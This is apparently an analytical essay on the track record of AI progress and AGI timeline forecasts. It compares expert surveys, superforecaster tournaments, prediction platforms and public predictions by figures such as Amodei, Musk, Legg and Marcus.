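Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't answer. This makes the results misleading only if respondents and non-respondents hold different views, and the possible biases point in both directions. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. If they also expect slower progress, the published dates are too early. AI Impacts found that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, which could make the dates too late. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

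AI Impacts has good evidence that people don't drop out of its surveys when they reach questions they dislike. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. The 15% response rate was normal for such a large survey and well above the 4% for a similar survey of AI researchers. But many of AI Impacts' checks concern whether people worried about AI are overrepresented, which matters more for its questions about extinction than for its timeline estimates.

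Low effort seems a bigger problem than non-response. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many subjects. Alexander points out that many respondents work on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. That would explain why a small change in wording can move their answers by 20 years. It would also explain how experts could miss achievements in their own field, since someone who works on robot arms has little reason to follow poker programs.

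Most respondents also have no practice at forecasting and never learn how their earlier answers turned out. Sarma and colleagues list anchoring, framing and selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Anchoring means that people stay too close to the first number they see, which here could be the 10, 20 or 40 years in the question. A bigger sample doesn't fix any of these problems, because averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person but not mistakes that most people share.

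The surveys' main advantage is that AI Impacts doesn't choose people for their opinions or their interest in AGI. Someone who reads only well-known forecasters will mostly hear from people who find the subject important enough to write about. The surveys show what researchers across the field think, how much they disagree, and that their expectations have changed a lot since 2022. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

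AI has progressed faster at language and mathematics than researchers predicted, but that may not be a reason to move the 2042 date earlier. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had progressed more slowly at games and robotics than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected. For instance, they gave the laundry-folding milestone an even chance of being met by early 2022, and it still hadn't been met a year later. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest, and researchers may have been too optimistic about those.

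## How accurate have superforecasters and prediction platforms been?

Few AI researchers practise forecasting, but some people do it for a living. The best known are superforecasters. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate 2% of participants. The company Good Judgment now certifies others as superforecasters if they do well in its own tournaments. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, so their accuracy on AI has to be assessed separately.

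### How these forecasters work

A forecaster usually starts with a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened before. If eight of a country's last ten coalition governments survived their first year, 80% is a sensible first guess for the next one. The forecaster then adjusts the guess for anything unusual about the current case.

Breaking a forecasting question into parts often helps. For an AI system to win a mathematics medal by a certain year, a company has to enter it in the competition, the system has to be good enough, and the judges have to accept the result. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 50% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps happen, the overall chance is 36%.

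Forecasters also revise their numbers as news arrives and discuss them with teammates. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls both habits essential and cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

Tournaments score forecasts with rules that reward honesty, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

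Organisers then combine the forecasts. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90%, 50% and 40%, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.21, but their average forecast of 60% scores a better 0.16. The average forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for combined forecasts by superforecasters and 0.195 for those by regular forecasters. But combining forecasts didn't help much on AI benchmarks, because most forecasters expected too little progress.

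### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The table shows the first year's results, from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

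| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters predicted just over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought was too optimistic, but a model reached that score three years early.

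The timing of the MATH result was partly luck. A new model's score came out on the day the forecasts resolved. The day before, the record was still about 7%, so with a slightly earlier deadline the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. But the forecasters were still wrong to give almost no probability to a jump of this size.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which could make them look overconfident. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance a wider range would have included the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

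Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. The group's software had no such limit, but it gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026. A model reached 50.3% in 2022.

The second year went better for some forecasters. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt registered in July 2022, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly missed MMLU again. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

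Sarma and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. This is hard to establish, because Steinhardt had no registered forecasts from researchers in the first year and relied on informal conversations. He thinks the researchers may have done better in the second year because they made formal predictions, with a small reward for accuracy.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

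The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for good written explanations (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

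Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than the AI experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
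| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad forecasts are treated as ordinary yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both of which are terrible. But language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four results, so they aren't four separate mistakes.

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

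Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend method. Many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which favored the simple methods. Even so, the result supports extending measured trends over a few years.

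### How the expert panel has done so far

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025, and its median date for AGI is 2050. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but Todd compared several of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's reports.

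| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected top models to saturate it by the end of 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% according to the institute, 53% by the end of 2025 according to Todd |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
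| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The two results for LiveCodeBench Pro don't match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The site keeps changing its problems, so Todd's 53% may come from a different set. The discrepancy matters little here, because even 33% was as high as the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

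Todd's figure for AI-assisted work is also puzzling. The panel's first report put AI-assisted work at about 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 would mean that most people expected no growth. He may have rounded the number or used a different measure.

Todd, a member of the panel, forecast faster progress than most but still underestimated it in both programming and mathematics. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they passed that a year early.

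Todd's comparison is somewhat biased towards finding forecasts that were too low. If someone predicts that AI company revenue will reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, revenue can exceed that in July, but nobody can say it has fallen short until the year is over. Todd's own median forecast was $225 billion by the end of the year, which may be too high. This bias can't explain the benchmark results, though, because models reached scores in 2025 and 2026 that the median expert expected around 2030.

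The panel may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Its members predicted when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably reached parity. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means their performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, so AI hasn't clearly beaten them yet.

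Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where quick access to data helps a lot. The human forecasters also couldn't discuss or update their answers as they normally would.

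### The forecast that wasn't a probability

The institute initially misreported one of the panel's best-known results. It had asked experts what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, rather than a slow or moderate one, best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. The experts' answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance they gave to the rapid scenario happening by 2030.

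The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can be very different from the chance the expert gives that scenario of winning a majority. For example, one expert might be sure that 26% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while another sees an 80% chance that 10% will choose it and a 20% chance that 90% will. The second expert's average is also 26% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90), so both might give the same answer. Yet the first thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of winning a majority, and the second gives it a 20% chance.

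Readers pointed this out, and in November 2025 the institute corrected its report. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. These answers don't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

### A survey that came much closer

Some forecasters predicted AI benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 people mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

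| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters follow AI closely, but they overestimated scores on SWE-bench and underestimated them on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method had the same two errors, with forecasts for January 2026 of 87% on SWE-bench and 66% on Cybench.

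The survey's FrontierMath result is less impressive because later respondents had a much easier question. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents also had to forecast only a year ahead, compared with two or three years for participants in the persuasion tournament.

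### Where expecting little change was right

Todd says he and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasters expect AI's economic effects to stay small for several more years. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about growth up to 2030. If AI progress is moderate, respondents expect AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even if progress is rapid, only people in the AI industry expect growth above 4% a year.

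GDP has so far been easier to forecast than benchmarks. Someone who assumed nothing would change would have done just as well, and so would someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s. Low GDP growth is also compatible with the surprising revenue figures, because $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of US GDP.

### How Metaculus's AGI dates have moved

On 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Metaculus's median was 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the first general system, according to Hadshar. Four years later the medians are September 2027 and November 2030. The date for the easier milestone has hardly changed, but the date for the harder one is almost ten years earlier.

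The crowd's forecast for when AI will pass the easier tests has stayed consistent, but the expected gap between passing those and passing the harder ones has shrunk from about twelve years to three. Neither question has resolved, so it is too early to say whether the 2022 forecasts were too late or the current ones are too early.

On the same day, superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave much later dates than Metaculus. Their question was harder than Metaculus's first milestone but easier than its second, so if they had agreed with Metaculus, their median would have been between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

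Few people have published scores for Metaculus's AI forecasts. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd equal with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. But he used only two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so he had to judge its participants by comparing their forecasts with Metaculus's newer ones. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than happened. Metaculus seems to have done better than the superforecasters on these two benchmarks, but the evidence is too limited to show that its AGI dates are reliable.

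### Why did skilled forecasters underestimate benchmarks?

One likely reason is that they used the wrong base rates. In politics, the best first guess is often that little will change, but scores on new AI benchmarks tend to rise quickly. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as on MATH.

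Forecasters may also have erred by thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds, but this would explain at most part of the error. They predicted that accuracy on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, an increase of 0.67 in log-odds. It rose to 50.3%, an increase of 2.6, so progress was almost four times as fast as predicted even in log-odds.

Some forecasters also didn't know what AI could already do. In the persuasion tournament's first stage, superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% at about the time these forecasts were due. Some superforecasters may have run out of time, and the experts may have heard about Minerva sooner. Superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

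Lack of AI knowledge can't fully explain the errors either, since the tournament's AI experts gave the actual results an average probability of only 25%. The most accurate forecasts came from people who followed AI closely and also made formal forecasts, such as Steinhardt in his second year and the AI Digest respondents. Both were forecasting only about a year ahead, so their success doesn't show that they could predict AI in 2035.

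### Do these misses say anything about distant dates?

The misses are some reason to expect AGI sooner than superforecasters said in 2022. If they were right about how much progress their milestone required, but progress is twice as fast as they assumed, their 38-year wait becomes 19 years and the date moves from 2060 to 2041. But they could also have been wrong about how much a high benchmark score matters, in which case the true date might be earlier or later than 2041.

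Many disagreements about AGI are about this second question. Epoch AI points out that Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, doesn't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks than Lifland does. He thinks benchmarks are less informative about how close AGI is. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate predictions about 2025 than people who expected it by 2030. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so a good one-year record doesn't show whose AGI date to trust.

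The institute found a similar result in the persuasion tournament, where people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

On distant questions, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, because the organisers could not wait until 2060 to pay them. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Superforecasters may have converged because they learned from each other, but the scoring also gave them a reason to move towards the group.

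Small changes in the question could also change superforecasters' answers a lot. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is almost the same period.

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would show who is good at predicting the next milestones, but not who is right about how far those milestones are from AGI. The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, but only five AI experts answered, so the question will be a better test of the superforecasters than of the experts.

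## How have predictions by named individuals fared?

Most famous predictions about AI come from individuals who chose their own question, wording and deadline, whereas surveys and tournaments put the same questions to many people. Many early predictions by individuals were far too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*.

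Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Three years later, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation. Simon's and Good's dates passed without such a machine, as did Minsky's if a generation is about thirty years.

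These men weren't typical of their field. Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, and his results suggest that most of them didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. His survey covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, but hardly anyone quotes it.

### A database of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint where someone had given a range.

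Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect poor results. People develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead gets no such feedback. The data seemed to confirm this. Predictions were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures.

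They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, so the theory found little support.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached the prediction. The label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons, but also non-experts who relied on experts. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation:

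| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions seem to differ. Predictions by AGI researchers resemble those of futurists more than those of other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen it because they already expected AGI soon. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that drawing predictions from such optimistic groups could make the median date about two decades too early.

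The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes any that looked further ahead. And "twenty years from now" refers to a different date depending on when someone says it. Simon's twenty years ended in 1985, while someone who said the same thing in 2009 was predicting 2029, which might still be right.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that has 65 predictions, with duplicates and survey averages removed. Among AGI researchers who made predictions from 2000 onwards, the median date was 2033, a few years later than Metaculus's current median. The habit of saying "about twenty years" suggests that people had little evidence for a particular date, but some of their dates could still be right.

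### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala cite this as a prediction that anyone can check without reinterpreting it. That description is a little generous, because a short chat with an untrained judge is much easier to pass than the two-hour adversarial test that Metaculus requires. The forecast is still open, and people may disagree about the result even after 2029.

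*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five case studies, including Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been unusually consistent. At the end of 2011, he forecast human-level AGI using a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve) with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. In September 2026 he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Inc. Russia reports that he raised this to 65% in November.

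Keeping the same number for so long can hide a change of mind. If Legg had kept his 2011 probability curve and only ruled out the years that had passed without AGI, by September 2026 it would have implied roughly a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. His 50% was therefore more optimistic than his original forecast implied, presumably because AI had progressed so fast.

Nobody can score Legg's forecast yet, and its deadline is slightly unclear. Inc. Russia's wording would normally mean before 2028 begins, while other reports say "by 2028", which could include the whole year. Legg does deserve some credit for not claiming an early success when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, but Legg said that Astra didn't seem to meet even OpenAI's definition.

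### Two detailed forecasts

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He anticipated models that reason in steps and use more compute when answering, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached roughly that level in online games in November 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories, a prediction that is hard to score and seems at best partly right.

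Kokotajlo's story probably has the best record of any detailed five-year forecast about AI. But he wrote it without probabilities, so it has no Brier score to compare with other people's. Some of the best-known praise for it comes from Scott Alexander, who later worked with him on *AI 2027*. The story also stops before AGI, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence for the AGI dates Kokotajlo now gives.

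Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extrapolated the growth in effective compute to argue that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could happen by 2027, and he called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". The outcome is still open, but a failure to reach AGI by 2027 would hardly prove him wrong, since something can be plausible and not happen. He also said that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He didn't say whether he meant on exams, where AI does so in many subjects, or at work, where it still falls short in many graduate jobs.

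### Amodei on AI-written code

Dario Amodei made a prediction that is much easier to check on 10 March 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that within a year "we may be in a world" where AI writes practically all code (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder*, 2026).

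He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took the first part of his prediction to cover all code produced anywhere. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it more charitably, as covering only Anthropic's own code, and concluded that it probably hadn't come true even there.

Amodei disagreed, telling Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly. If the other teams were well below 90%, the company as a whole was probably below it too.

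The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code. The estimate drew on industry surveys, but a chatbot's summary of surveys isn't a reliable measurement.

Later evidence was more favorable to Amodei. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The blogger behind Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided that Amodei was wrong mainly because his remarks were too facile.

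The three-to-six-month prediction failed, even on the charitable reading. The twelve-month prediction could not fail, because the word "may" allows for either outcome. Counting lines is also a poor way to measure AI's contribution because, as the blogger jessicata points out, anyone can write a script that generates many lines of code.

Amodei made a more ambitious prediction at Davos in January 2026. According to InformatiqueNews' *Le patron d'Anthropic, Dario Amodei, nous fait froid dans le dos*, he said that within six to twelve months Claude Code could do most or all of a software engineer's work, from identifying users' needs to deploying the software. That forecast runs until January 2027, and Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is also still open.

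### Musk's moving dates

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given at least four dates for AI that matches or exceeds people.

| When he said it | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI by 2029 | Open |
| November 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest human in about three years | Missed, if it means smarter in every field |
| 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed on the same reading |
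| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything, in 2025 or else 2026 "for sure" | Missed for 2025, open until the end of 2026 |

Musk's predicted wait for AGI fell from seven years in 2022 to about one year in 2024, and was still about one year in 2025. He hedged the third claim with "probably" but made the fourth "for sure". If AGI arrives in 2028, that would support his 2022 prediction and count against the other three.

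### Have the sceptics done better?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, has one clear success. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Jessicata judged the prediction correct. A reader objected that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably complete one more of the tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but that wouldn't have been enough to prove Marcus wrong.

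Marcus did much worse on mathematics. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress in AI mathematics in July 2025, and that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Jessicata's collection includes a 2025 prediction by Schmidt that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 14 months after the July forecast.

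Stronger evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is another of the Millennium Prize Problems. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof had more than 17 million lines of Lean code. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished independent technical checks a week later, and that the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, hasn't yet recognised the proof.

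If either proof holds up, Marcus was wrong about whether AI could do this, and Schmidt was wrong by only a few months. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict.

Marcus also challenged Musk to a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029, which is a better test than an insult because the two sides would have to agree on terms. He predicted that in 2026 humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product". That prediction is nearly due, but whether it proves correct depends on what counts as "very little".

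Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, said in a January 2022 interview that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the following year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. LeCun could reply that a correct answer in words doesn't show an understanding of the physical world, but then he would need to name another test that a text-trained model will fail.

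His broader view is that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. It has no deadline, so only a language model that reached that level could prove it wrong. Developers also keep adding images, tools and reinforcement learning to their models, so a system that reached human level might not qualify as a language model. The claim may be right, but it is too vague to count in his favor.

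Jessicata scored one of her own sceptical predictions by the same standard. In 2023 she wrote a prompt asking for a sequence of 20 words with a certain pattern of repeated words, and guessed that in 2025 AI would still fail at a similar task that is easy for people. She judged her prediction wrong and said she had underestimated reasoning models.

### Why public predictions are a biased sample

Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, she judged one correct, one partly correct and nine wrong or probably wrong. Eight of those nine predicted more than happened. One was that the AI agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs within six months. Another was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, where the best result was about 37%. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) similarly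 listed one success among five settled forecasts. The failures included a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

Superforecasters and expert panels made the opposite mistake in their benchmark forecasts. The two results are compatible because the panels answered questions someone else chose, while both of these collections include only predictions that people wanted to make publicly. Jessicata says that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, and the ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions. Many of the public predictions were also about jobs or human-level AI in general, where there has been much less change than in test scores.

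AI Impacts tried to measure this effect by comparing older public predictions with surveys of similar people. The survey dates were about a decade later, although individual comparisons ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. AGI dates collected from interviews and social media are therefore likely to be earlier than those a typical member of the same profession would give.

People also remember the predictions that came true. Suppose ten people each name a different year from 2027 to 2036 for AGI. If it arrives in that decade, one of them will be exactly right, even if all ten chose at random, and that person will probably become famous for it. Similarly, someone who makes ten unrelated claims, each with a 20% chance of coming true, has an 89% chance of getting at least one right.

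Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose the most favourable interpretation, as Amodei did when he counted teams instead of the whole company. This bias isn't inevitable, since Legg and jessicata graded themselves more harshly. Still, outsiders should read the original prediction before accepting anyone's score.

Company leaders have money at stake too. A prediction that AI will soon write all code is good advertising for a company that sells a coding agent, and a prediction of AGI within a few years helps to attract investors. Sceptics can have similar interests. LeCun now has a start-up, AMI Labs, whose approach is more valuable if language models turn out to be a dead end. A commercial motive is a reason to give more weight to the evidence behind a forecast than to the speaker's seniority, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

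### Were company leaders right but too early?

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He says a forecaster would have done pretty well over the past year and a half by assuming that anything the leaders said was six months away would take six to 18 months.

Amodei's prediction about code roughly fits. He allowed three to six months, and after about ten months some engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI wrote all their code. Schmidt no longer runs a company, but his forecast fits too, if the proofs hold up. In 2024, the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but a different OpenAI model may have solved one nine months after his deadline.

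These cases all come from coding and mathematics, where progress has been fastest, and the suggestion has less support elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, though Altman's prediction is as hedged as the second half of Amodei's claim. Agents clearly do more work now than they did then, but without a threshold for joining the workforce, nobody can say how late he was. Musk's claims about AI smarter than everyone haven't come true at all, so there is no delay to measure.

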